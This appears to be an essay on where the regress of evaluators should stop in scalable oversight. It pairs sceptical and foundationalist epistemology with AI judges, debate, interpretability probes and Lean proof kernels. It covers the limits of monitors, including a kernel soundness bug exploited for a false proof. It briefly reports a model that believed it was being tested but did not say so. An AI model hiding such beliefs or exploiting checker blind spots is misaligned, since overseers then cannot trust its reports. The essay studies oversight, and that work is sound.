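# Where the regress of evaluators should stop in scalable oversight

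## Why an evaluator needs evaluating, and the classic answers to the regress

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems on work that people cannot judge directly. The problem, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, is how people can reliably supervise an AI system whose abilities may exceed those of whoever checks its work. Most proposals add further evaluators. An evaluator is any person, model or procedure that gives a verdict on a piece of work or on another verdict. These evaluators can also be wrong. If each verdict can be trusted only when a further evaluator supports it, the series of evaluators has no obvious end. This is called the regress of evaluators. Anyone who wants to act on a verdict therefore needs a stopping point, which is a verdict or check that they accept without a further evaluator.

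Suppose a bank has a program of 10,000 lines, and an AI model reports that it contains no error that could corrupt customers' accounts. Nobody at the bank has time to read the code. The bank could ask a second model to check the report, but *Minimal Oversight* (2026) lists three known faults in models that judge other models' output: they favour answers because of where they appear, long answers, and their own answers. A third model could check the second for these faults, but it may well share them.

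A human reviewer does not obviously end the regress. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike discusses a very similar case, a model that writes an entire code base, and notes that people are not that good at finding bugs. A reviewer who thinks the model knows more than she does may also defer to it, a risk that *Confirmation bias* (2025) discusses. Leike's remedy is to have another model point out possible bugs, because confirming a bug is much easier than finding one. This works well when the helper model points out a bug, because the reviewer then has a line to look at and an input to try. But the bank's verdict is that there are no bugs, which gives her no such line or input to check. Leike grants that the helper may miss some problems, so her confidence that a program has no bugs depends on how thorough the helper was, and somebody has to evaluate that.

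Mahran (2026) argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that any evaluator can certify only the distinctions it can detect. Certifying the limits of that ability would require a more discerning evaluator, which has limits of its own, so the regress "has no privileged end point".

### The ancient argument

The structure is about two thousand years old. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, describes five "modes", stock moves by which a sceptic brings an opponent to suspend judgement. Tradition credits them to an earlier sceptic, Agrippa. Two of them open a dispute: people disagree about the matter, and how a thing appears depends on who is judging it. The modes of regress, circularity and hypothesis then block the ways of settling it. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

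1. Someone asserts a claim, and someone else disputes it.
2. The speaker offers a reason for the claim.
3. A reason supports a claim only if the speaker already has justification for the reason, so the opponent can dispute the reason as well.
4. If the opponent keeps going, the speaker must give a new reason every time, come back to something already in dispute, or stop at something with no reason behind it.
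5. A speaker who gives a new reason every time never reaches a starting point for the argument.
6. A speaker who comes back to a disputed claim has two claims each waiting for the other to confirm it.
7. A speaker who stops has merely assumed the last claim, and the opponent may assume the opposite with equal right.
8. So no claim ends up with justification, and the thing to do is suspend judgement.

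The three-way choice in step 4 is now usually called the Münchhausen trilemma. The German philosopher Hans Albert named it in 1968 after the baron who pulled himself and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair.

Sextus has another argument against stopping at an assumption. If assuming something helps to prove a claim, we might as well assume the claim itself. A bank manager who may assume that the last reviewer is right could instead dismiss all the reviewers and assume that the program is sound. Any defence of a stopping point has to explain why stopping there is better than assuming the conclusion.

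### The classic answers

Foundationalists deny step 7. They hold that some beliefs, the basic ones, are justified without getting their justification from any other belief, and that all other justified beliefs ultimately depend on these. My belief that I have a headache is a common candidate. The counterpart in an oversight scheme is a basic verdict, which people may rely on without a further evaluator to check it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out that the regress argument shows at most that justification must have foundations if there is any justification at all, and a radical sceptic does not accept that there is any.

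Coherentists deny step 3. They hold that beliefs support one another within a system, rather than in a line from one belief to the next. Justification belongs primarily to the whole system, and a single belief is justified by fitting into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* compares this to a trial, where witnesses who agree can secure a verdict that none of them could have secured alone.

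Infinitists accept step 5 but deny that it leads to step 8, because they think a claim can be justified without a starting point. They hold that justification requires an unending series of reasons with no repeats, because no reason is immune to a legitimate challenge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology*, infinitists grant that every chain of reasons anyone cites comes to an end. They insist only that if someone challenges the last reason, the speaker must give another.

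Sceptics accept the whole argument, including step 8. A more recent response, called default trust, objects to the argument's first move. On this view, the question "how do you know?" does not by itself oblige anyone to answer, and a person may rely on a source until there is a specific reason to doubt it.

### When a regress does harm

An endless series can be harmless, as with the natural numbers, each of which has a successor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* describes one kind of problem that can arise when a series is supposed to explain where something comes from. In its example, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain ends, however far back, the last lender has one bag fewer and is the source of Anne's sugar. If it never ends, Anne has gained a bag but nobody has lost one, so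 the chain doesn't explain where her sugar came from.

Some philosophers think this worry proves less than it seems to. Ricki Bliss, writing about things that depend on other things for their existence, distinguishes why each member of a series has some property from why anything has it at all. An endless series can explain the first for every member without explaining the second. Graham Priest imagines an endless row of objects in which each becomes active only if the one before it makes it active. The rule is satisfied whether all the objects are active or all are passive, and nothing in the row settles which is the case. Similarly, a chain in which every evaluator rightly approves the one below could leave exactly the same record of approvals as a chain in which every evaluator wrongly does so.

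Whether an endless series is harmful also depends on whether each item gets its property from the next. Bob Hale calls an explanation transmissive when one item has a property partly because the next item has it, as when each person borrows sugar from the next. Peter Klein, the main modern defender of infinitism, argues that reasons need not be transmissive, because a reason can support a claim simply by making it probable, and the reason's own justification is no part of why it does so. On his view, an endless series of reasons can therefore be harmless.

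The same distinction applies to the bank. If the third model runs the program on fresh inputs and compares the balances, it adds new evidence. If it only reads and accepts the second model's report, the bank may have little more evidence than that report already provided. Each evaluator takes time and money, so real chains are short and always end with a last evaluator, which may be a model that nobody has ever checked.

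### From beliefs to verdicts

The trilemma about justifying beliefs with reasons also applies to justifying verdicts with evaluations. Either the chain of evaluators never ends, or evaluators vouch for one another, or some evaluator goes unevaluated. The two cases differ in some ways, though.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a principle with two requirements. To be justified in believing P on the basis of E, a person must be justified in believing E and in believing that E makes P probable. Someone who predicts Fred's death from a short line on his palm fails the second requirement, even if he has measured the line correctly. Now let E be "the second model reported no errors" and P be "the program is sound". The bank can confirm E by looking at a screen. The regress starts at the second requirement, because the whole dispute is about whether such a report makes it likely that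 the program is sound.

That matters because many philosophers reject the probability clause. Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, argues that it confuses having a justified belief with having a justified belief about one's justification. In his view, my belief is justified as long as some valid principle covers it, even if I know nothing about the principle, and so the regress "never gets started". This answer doesn't extend to evaluators, because Alston treats relying on another person's claim as a different case: "My access to p is through your access", and so I need justification for supposing that you have that access. The bank relies on its models in the same way.

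Alston is not entirely strict about this. Elsewhere in the same paper, he suggests that a man who correctly but unthinkingly assumes his local newspaper is reliable can still learn the news from it. Perhaps a bank with a good model could learn in the same way that its program is sound, but it could not show this to a regulator. Alston himself insists that being justified is different from showing that one is justified, and oversight usually requires showing it.

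Another change is that a verdict, unlike a belief about a headache, can be used as a reward in training as well as for information. The system under evaluation then shifts towards whatever wins approval, which may not be good work. An evaluator with an excellent record may therefore become less reliable once a developer starts training against it.

Suspending judgement also has more serious consequences for the bank than for a philosopher, who can leave a question open for life. The bank has to run the new program or keep running the old one, and either choice can lose people money.

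### What makes a verdict reliable, and what entitles anyone to rely on it

Discussions of oversight often conflate reliability and entitlement. An evaluator's reliability is how often its verdicts are right on a certain kind of task, while entitlement is whether a person has the right to rely on a verdict.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* describes two cases that the philosopher Fred Dretske uses to distinguish the right to trust a source from the source's reliability. In the first, someone has evidence that they have taken a mind-altering drug but goes on trusting their eyes. Even if their eyesight is working reliably, they have lost the right to rely on it. In the second, a computer feeds illusions to a brain in a vat, giving it exactly the experiences of an ordinary person. Nearly everything it believes about its surroundings is false, yet Dretske thinks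 it has as much right to its beliefs as the ordinary person does. Tyler Burge ties the right to trust a source more closely to reliability. He holds that a warranted belief must come from a source that is reliable in normal conditions, though the believer need not be able to prove that it is. Both philosophers agree that reasons for doubt can defeat an entitlement.

The bank's model might be right about 999 such programs in 1,000 while nobody at the bank has grounds for thinking so. Or the bank might have good grounds for trust, having tested the model carefully on old programs with known errors and seen it catch every one, but then give it a kind of program on which it fails. Adding an evaluator can also improve reliability without improving the grounds for trust, or the reverse. A second model that catches real errors makes the combined verdict more reliable even if nobody has audited that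 model. An audit of the first model may give the bank better grounds for trust without changing any verdicts.

Leike proposes measuring the reliability side by planting a subtle flaw in a real answer and checking whether the evaluator finds it. Whoever planted the flaw knows the right verdict. Whether a good score entitles the bank to rely on the evaluator for natural errors depends on how closely the planted errors resemble them.

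Dretske holds that we are entitled to accept what we are powerless to reject, as when we open our eyes and see a bright screen. This account does not help much here, because people can reject a model's report on a banking program. If they are entitled to rely on such reports, the entitlement must have some other source.

### The main designs

*Confirmation bias* describes the usual setting as a powerful model that people do not trust and a weaker judge that they do trust. The judge is the evaluator that assesses a piece of work or decides between two arguments. The main designs differ in how they help the judge or what they replace it with.

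- **Human review and mechanical checks:** a person, or a procedure such as a software test, gives the final verdict.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge.
- **Recursive decomposition:** people or models split a hard question into easier ones, repeatedly, until someone can answer or judge each piece directly. In a close relative that Leike describes, recursive reward modelling, people train an assistant on tasks they can judge and then use it to help them judge harder ones, level by level. He calls knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem.
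- **Panels of judges:** several models judge the same work and pool their verdicts.
- **Consistency training:** developers train a model so that its answers agree with one another.
- **Judges of judges:** a further model, the meta-judge, evaluates the verdicts of other judges.
- **A single AI judge:** people use one model's verdicts as they come and investigate when something looks wrong.

Each design seems to rely on one of the classic answers other than scepticism, which would accept none of the designs' verdicts. The pairings below are hypotheses, and some may be wrong. For example, *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a review of the field, reports that panels, which combine several models into one evaluator, have improved agreement with human judgements on several benchmarks. If that is why people trust a panel, its support comes from the human judgements, and the agreement among its members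 matters less than it appears to.

| Design | Where trust stops in the bank's case | Answer it appears to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Human review and mechanical checks | The reviewer's verdict or the test result | Foundationalism |
| Debate | A human verdict on one disputed piece of code | Foundationalism |
| Recursive decomposition | Verdicts on many small pieces of code | Foundationalism |
| Panels of judges | Agreement among several models | Coherentism |
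| Consistency training | Agreement among one model's own answers | Coherentism |
| Judges of judges | Nowhere fixed; the bank can always add another judge | Infinitism |
| A single AI judge | The model's report, until a specific doubt arises | Default trust |

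## The sceptical answer: no evaluator can be certified

Sceptics about oversight claim that nobody can certify an evaluator, that is, show it to be good enough for its job without relying on another evaluator whose quality is just as open to doubt. They can accept that some evaluators are good. If their claim is true, every stopping point in the designs above rests on an assumption.

### The problem of the criterion

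Suppose the bank wants to pick the best of five models to judge its code. It could give all five the same programs and compare their verdicts with the right ones, but somebody has to supply the right verdicts. If people at the bank could do that for programs of 10,000 lines, they would not need a model. If they ask a model to do it, they first have to pick that model.

Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces it to Book 2 of Sextus's *Outlines* and says that philosophers still discuss it mainly because of Roderick Chisholm. In Montaigne's version, as Chisholm paraphrases it in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982), we need a procedure for telling true appearances from false ones. To know that the procedure is good, we have to know that it sorts appearances correctly, which requires already knowing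 which ones are true.

Chisholm compares this with sorting apples. We can sort apples because we already know how good ones look, feel and taste. With beliefs, we are still looking for a method of sorting, and if we look for a good method of choosing one, we face the same question about that method.

Chisholm separates the question of what we know from the question of how we decide whether we know it. Those he calls methodists start with a criterion and use it to work out what they know. Locke did this when he required good beliefs to come from sense experience. Particularists start with cases they are sure of, such as "this is a hand", and work out criteria that fit them. Sceptics say that we can't answer either question until we have answered the other, so we can answer neither.

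People who build AI judges use both non-sceptical approaches. A team that writes a rubric and trusts whichever judge follows it is methodist. A team that collects items with known verdicts and keeps the judge that agrees with them most often is particularist, and so is Leike's proposal to plant flaws. Chisholm objects that the methodist's criterion is sweeping and arbitrary, and that it can exclude good beliefs along with bad ones. Hume applied Locke's criterion so strictly that he was left with little beyond his own sensations. A rubric that fails any function without a test would similarly exclude a lot of sound banking code.

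Chisholm sides with the particularists, but he admits that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question". His only defence of particularism is that we do know many things, which particularists already assume. Oversight has a further difficulty, because Chisholm's cases are easy ones, such as whether we have hands, whereas the bank needs a judge for cases where nobody is sure.

As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, sceptics beg the question too, because they assume without argument that neither question can be answered independently of the other. So the problem of the criterion shows that the bank's choice of judge depends on something the bank has not independently established, but not that the judge is bad, or even that the bank was unreasonable to choose it. That dependence is enough to support scepticism about certification.

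### What an evaluator can tell apart

Mahran reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point, the distinctions an evaluator can draw. His partition theory goes like this:

1. Take the set of all inputs that an evaluator might receive, such as programs or worked solutions.
2. Write P(s) for what the evaluator perceives when it receives input s. It cannot tell two inputs s and t apart when P(s) = P(t).
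3. This divides the inputs into classes, each containing inputs that look the same to the evaluator. The division is the evaluator's partition.
4. Assume that whatever the evaluator does depends on the input only through what it perceives. Its verdict on s then has the form g(P(s)), where g is some rule.
5. If P(s) = P(t), then g(P(s)) = g(P(t)), so the evaluator gives both inputs the same verdict.

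Step 5 is the lemma that perception bounds judgement. A longer rubric changes the rule g, but if it doesn't change P, it can't help an evaluator distinguish two inputs that look the same to it. A new tool can help, because a judge that runs a program may notice differences it would miss by reading the code. Mahran allows a study to count a model together with its tools as a single evaluator.

His worked example has twenty inputs. Each is a solution to a problem, with reasoning that is either valid or flawed and a final answer from 0 to 9. The judge reads only the final answer, so its partition has ten classes, each containing one valid and one flawed solution with the same answer.

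Suppose the right answer is 7, and the judge should accept only the solution that reaches 7 by valid reasoning. It must either accept both solutions ending in 7 or reject both, so it is wrong about one of them. It can still be right about the other eighteen. The best possible judge of this kind therefore scores 19 out of 20, and its one mistake comes where good and bad reasoning lead to the same answer.

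Mahran uses the example to ask what the judge can learn about another model. The judge sends the model a solution and accepts any reply that looks the same to the judge. A model that reads only final answers can always send back a valid solution with the right digit, so it passes all twenty times. A model that also reads the reasoning can send exactly the same replies, so the judge can't tell which kind of model it is testing. The judge does catch a model that misreads an 8 as a 3, because that model has to reply to both digits in the same way, and no single reply can match both.

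We can add an observer that reads only the reasoning and sorts solutions into two classes, valid and flawed. It can't tell a 3 from an 8, but it separates exactly the pairs that the judge can't, so together they distinguish all twenty solutions and can identify the one acceptable solution without error. They can also catch the model that always returns valid reasoning, because that model now fails on all ten flawed solutions.

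Mahran proves in general that a new evaluator lets a group tell more inputs apart if and only if it separates some pair that no existing member separates. It does not have to be better overall. A second copy of the same judge fails this test, although averaging several votes might still reduce random error, which the theory does not model. How much the mistakes of real models overlap has to be measured.

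### "Not length but grounding"

In an appendix, Mahran returns to his point that certifying any evaluator would take a sharper one. If there are finitely many inputs, a chain of ever sharper evaluators must end with one that separates every pair of inputs. The problem, he writes, is "not length but grounding", because every step relies on an evaluator that nobody has certified.

In the twenty-item example, the judge and the observer together have reached the end of the chain. We know this only because the example stipulates that solutions differ in two ways and no others. If they also differed in whether the writer had copied the question correctly, there would be forty solutions, and the pair would again fail to distinguish some of them, without either member noticing any difference from the original case.

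Mahran argues that a weaker party can partly certify a stronger one. If a model gives different verdicts on two programs that look the same to a manager, the manager learns that the model has detected a difference between them, but not which program is sound.

The lemma is hard to dispute once we grant step 4, but the conclusion about certification is less secure. A judge only has to separate inputs that call for different verdicts, so one that reads only final answers can mark a multiple-choice exam. Certifying it for that job requires only an answer key, not a sharper evaluator in general. The bank's programs have no answer key, however, and asking for one leads back to Chisholm's problem.

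The observer with two classes exposes a blind spot in a judge with ten, so under Mahran's theory people may be able to show that a very capable evaluator is inadequate even if they could never show that it is adequate. An evaluator that draws every relevant distinction may still give wrong verdicts. Mahran treats telling inputs apart as necessary but not sufficient for competence, so certification would have to cover more than his theory does. His partitions are also exact, while real judges tell inputs apart by degrees.

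### Stacking judges that see only text

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, look at what information reaches an evaluator rather than at what the evaluator can distinguish. They imagine a user asking a model what a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto concluded about mitochondrial decay. The study might exist and the model might report it correctly, or the model might have invented the same sentence about a study that doesn't exist. A supervisor who sees only the text, and lacks the resources to look up the study, observes the same thing in either case.

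Adding judges doesn't help if each one works only from what the previous judge passed on. If the first judge observes O₁, the second observes some function of it, O₂ = f₁(O₁), the third observes O₃ = f₂(O₂), and so on. If O₁ is the same in both worlds, so is every later observation. Replacing verdicts with probabilities makes no difference, because a probability calculated from the same observation is also the same.

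The argument assumes that the judges see only the text, and not, for example, the probabilities that the model gave to each word. It also assumes that checking the claim takes more work than they can do, and that they do not look anything up or ask questions of their own. The result applies to supervising a model in use, but not to labelling training data, where annotators may be able to take as long as they like on each item.

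Mason and Anand say their result does not cover a second judge that goes back to the original work, or a system that passes extra information between judges, such as a record of the documents the model retrieved. Much ordinary practice falls under these exceptions. The bank's third model would usually have the code as well as the second model's report. Even with no new information, it might detect something the second model missed, since two readers of the same program can have different partitions. But when a true claim and a false one produce the same text, no reader of that text can tell them apart.

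Their own experiment suggests that text often does contain signs of whether an answer is correct. They put 200 questions to four fairly small open models. Half the questions had no true answer, because they asked about things like invented people and diseases. The models' answers were right 75.8% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87.6% when a supervisor checked 30% of the answers, chosen by length. Checking a random 30% would give about 83%, if the supervisor corrected every error found. Length helped because invented answers tended to be wordy.

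The supervisor did even better, at 90.2%, when it chose by entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over possible next words. The theorem does not cover entropy because entropy comes from inside the model. But entropy misled the supervisor about citations, because the models produced invented references with lower entropy than real ones.

Somebody also had to decide which of the models' answers were right. The first automatic scorer was only 68.8% accurate, so Mason and Anand replaced it with a mixture of programmed checks and a language model. They then compared the new scorer with a human reviewer, who was a co-author, on 80 answers, and the two agreed on 75. The regress stopped with that reviewer in this experiment, and it is hard to see what else they could have done except add more reviewers.

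### Reliable without being certified

Many philosophers reject the sceptic's assumption that trust requires certification. Externalists hold that a belief can be justified by something the believer cannot show or even know about. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* defines the best-known version, process reliabilism, as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it and the believer has no defeaters, meaning reasons that count against it. On this view, a bank with a reliable judge can have justified beliefs about its code even though nobody has certified the judge.

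This reply works well against anyone who infers that all verdicts are worthless, but it is less useful to someone who has to choose a judge. Two banks could have identical paperwork even though one uses a reliable judge and the other uses an unreliable one whose errors have not yet been discovered. A reliabilist would say that only the first bank has justified beliefs about its programs, but neither bank can tell whether its own judge is the reliable one.

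Reliabilism, the view that reliable processes justify beliefs, has a well-known difficulty called bootstrapping, which arises if we try to certify a judge by its record. In an example by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge but has never checked whether it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and concludes that the gauge was right. After doing this every day for ten days, she decides that the gauge has a perfect record. Each step looks acceptable under reliabilism, but she has plainly not tested the gauge.

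A developer can't check a judge's accuracy by having it mark 1,000 programs and then scoring those marks against the judge's own opinion of the programs. A judge that gives the same verdict each time will score 100%, even if its verdicts are wrong.

Stewart Cohen argues that the difficulty arises not just for reliabilism but for any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before anyone has justification for thinking the source reliable. Some philosophers avoid it by claiming that we can know without any experience that perception is reliable. Even if they are right about perception, nobody could claim to know without experience that a language model reading banking software is reliable.

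Alston calls arguments like Roxanne's epistemically circular. Anyone who uses them has to trust the source in order to obtain the premises, although the premises do not include the conclusion. He thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the source was reliable. This does little to help the bank, which wants to use the argument to find out whether the source is reliable.

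Philosophers disagree about how much of this reasoning to reject. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds recent defences of bootstrapped knowledge inadequate and attributes the fault to a more general kind of circularity. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think a blanket ban goes too far and that fairly modest restrictions are enough. One natural restriction is that the test must be able to contradict the source. Roxanne's test could not have contradicted the gauge, but a dipstick in the tank could have. Similarly, money missing from an account could contradict the bank's judge.

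The objection therefore rules out records that a judge scores for itself, but not records scored by something else, which can be very good evidence. Those records depend on whatever does the scoring, such as the dipstick, and a determined sceptic will question that too. But the bank may have better grounds for trusting account balances than for trusting a model's opinion of 10,000 lines of code. Defenders of default trust disagree with the sceptic on a separate question, which is whether the bank may simply trust a source until something goes wrong.

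### Reading a model's internal activity

Both formal results leave open the possibility of giving the evaluator something new to observe. The most discussed candidate is a model's activations, the numbers it computes while working. Interpretability researchers try to determine what these numbers represent.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team considers this urgent. Developers rely a good deal on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. The team is increasingly concerned that such reading will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. If the trend continues, evaluators that see only text will more often be in the position of the supervisor in the Yamamoto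 case.

Activations can show a difference where the text shows none, so in Mahran's terms they can refine a group's partition. They are much better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. If a probe, a tool that reads activations, responds differently to two inputs, the model must represent them differently. But the model may still distinguish inputs that get the same response, unless the probe loses none of the information in the activations it reads. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little".

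For the bank, a probe would therefore be like Leike's bug-finding helper, much more useful when it flags a faulty line than when it finds nothing. A complete account of how a model works might close this gap. But Anthropic's team has shifted its main aim from pursuing one to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

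A tool that translates activations into words is also an evaluator, and people have to decide whether to believe it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which the developers can measure without human judgment. But a good reconstruction shows only that the second copy could use the description. The description might still mislead a person, and the training did not explicitly reward faithful descriptions.

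The tool has nonetheless made important findings. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. These checks could have contradicted the tool, unlike Roxanne's record, which could never have contradicted her gauge.

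According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), many monitoring techniques are new and have poorly understood limits. Anthropic runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey reports that the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

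## Stopping at a basic verdict: foundationalism, human judgement and mechanical checks

Foundationalists deny that every stopping point is a mere assumption. Anyone who builds an oversight scheme on their view has to explain what supports the scheme's basic verdicts, since no further evaluator does.

### From Aristotle to modest foundationalism

Aristotle's argument, in the *Posterior Analytics*, concerns demonstration, by which he means proof from premises that we know. It runs roughly like this:

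1. We know some things by demonstration.
2. We know a thing by demonstration only if we know the premises.
3. If we knew every premise by demonstration, our demonstrations would either go back for ever or come round in a circle.
4. Nobody can get through an endless series of premises.
5. A circular demonstration proves only that a claim is true if it is true, and we can prove that about any claim at all.
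6. So we know some premises without demonstration.

A sceptic can still reject step 1, and Aristotle knew of people who did. He thought that we reach the first premises through perception and induction, and know them better than anything we prove from them.

Descartes wanted basic beliefs that could not be false and inferences from them that could not fail. Very few beliefs meet that standard. I may be certain that I seem to see a desk, but I can't deduce from this that the desk exists. Modest foundationalists, who became prominent in the 1970s, allow basic beliefs to be fallible and to make other beliefs merely probable. They still hold that a basic belief needs no other belief to support it. On this view, my experience of seeing a desk justifies my belief that there is one, although I would lose that justification if I learned that I was looking at a hologram.

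Modest foundationalists expect human reviewers to make mistakes. They need only show that a reviewer's verdict has some support that does not come from another evaluator. Critics of human review often list reviewers' mistakes, but such a list refutes only the claim that reviewers are infallible.

### Sellars's dilemma

Wilfrid Sellars doubted that anything could provide that kind of support. Philosophers usually draw a dilemma from his *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), which Laurence BonJour later sharpened. Suppose I use my experience of a red apple to justify my belief that there is one in front of me. If the experience has no content, meaning that it doesn't represent the world as being a certain way, it is like a bump on the head, which might cause a belief but gives me no reason to think the belief true. If it has content, the content might be wrong, so I need some justification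 for accepting it and the regress continues.

Sellars also gave the example of John, who sells ties in a shop that has just installed electric lighting. John tells a customer that a tie is green, but when the customer takes him outside, he sees that it is blue. Sellars concluded that a person's report of a colour has authority only if she knows that such reports, made in such conditions, reliably indicate that colour. Her report depends on this further knowledge, so it is not a foundation.

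Many foundationalists accept that experiences have content but deny that they therefore need justification. People form beliefs for good or bad reasons, but it makes no sense to ask whether someone was justified in having an experience. James Pryor argues that if someone's experience presents an apple as red, she has justification for believing that it is red unless she has some reason for doubt. Opponents find it odd that a state that cannot be justified could justify a belief.

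Richard Fumerton, and BonJour after he abandoned coherentism, appeal to direct awareness. When I am in pain, I am aware of the pain and that the thought "I am in pain" fits it. This may work for pain, but nobody is directly aware of the soundness of a banking program. Reliabilists avoid the dilemma because they do not require a process to give the believer a reason, but the bank would still have to find out which of its processes are reliable.

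Sellars's dilemma applies fairly directly to evaluators. Somebody has to interpret a signal that contains no claim about the work, such as a green light on a screen, and somebody has to give a reason to believe a signal that does contain one, such as "this program is sound".

### A human's considered judgement

John Rawls used the term "considered judgements" for moral judgements that people make when the usual excuses for error do not apply, such as being upset or having something to gain from the answer. We can extend the idea to a reviewer at the bank who has enough time, understands the programming language and will not lose her bonus if the launch is late.

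Suppose she looks at one line and sees that it charges a fee twice. Her verdict makes a claim, and Pryor's answer seems to fit it well because she understands the line, it strikes her as charging twice, and she has no reason to doubt herself. But if she concludes that all 10,000 lines are sound, she is relying on hundreds of smaller verdicts, her memory of them, and an assumption that she missed nothing. So a human verdict is a plausible foundation only when a person can take in the whole item at once. This is one reason debate and recursive decomposition ask people leaf questions, the small questions at which the splitting stops.

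John's mistake about the tie suggests that the reviewer could misjudge even small items. She probably learned to recognise good code by reading code that people wrote, where clear names and helpful comments often go with careful thinking. A model can produce both whether or not its code works. Like John under electric light, she may be judging in misleading conditions without knowing it. Modest foundationalists would say that her verdicts are justified until she learns about this, but the bank's customers could lose money in the meantime. Such systematic errors become more serious when a developer trains a model on her verdicts.

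Human judgement is more reliable when the question is what people want. If the bank's directors say no customer should lose money through rounding, nobody knows better than they do whether they want that. They might change their minds when they see what it costs, but no proof or experiment could replace their decision.

### A proof checker and its small trusted core

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs for a computer to check. As Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*, its designers built it around a small trusted component, the kernel. A person or model can search for a proof by any means, but must submit the complete derivation to the kernel, which rejects any step that its rules do not allow. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people had to trust the kernel,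 the axioms and the statement of the theorem, but not the model that wrote the proof.

The kernel's verdict is only that a certain statement follows from certain axioms. People have good reasons to believe such verdicts, since the kernel is small enough for experts to read and has had few serious bugs over many years. But in July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even, or tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel, which Lean's developers fixed within about an hour of receiving a report. Nanoda, a separately written checker, had also accepted the disproof, because the version used was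 a week old and still contained an unrelated bug.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, drew a lesson from this about independent checkers, writing that he knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. So a separately written checker seems to help, provided people keep it up to date.

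Lean's developers have since tried to make the kernel itself more trustworthy. In October 2026 they began to distribute con-leche, a checker with a proof of its own consistency. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

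But Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and that proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program might also have bugs. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a different programming language and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm, again with a tool that relies on Lean.

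The regress of evaluators has therefore reappeared inside the trusted core. Checking the proof about con-leche with the official kernel is better than Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge, because the kernel could have rejected the proof. A sceptic can still ask why anyone trusts the official kernel. People trust it because they have read it, attacked it and repaired it, and a modest foundationalist can reasonably stop there.

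### Whether the theorem is the right one

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was including Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add more. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) quotes a warning from the repository that some results without Lean versions "could have issues".

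The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, according to the Xena Project blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), although about 45% of the 722 did.

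This is only weak evidence that checking works. There was only one error, and 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a randomly placed error would more likely than not have been in one of those. The better reason to trust the checked results is that a kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign.

The Xena Project is more concerned about what the checked results mean. Its example is a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. This version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as properly formed.

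That slip would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the theorem. A mis-stated theorem does more damage when it is true. Suppose the bank asks for a proof that no transfer changes the total of all customers' balances. A model might prove this about a program that always pays the wrong customer or never moves any money, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

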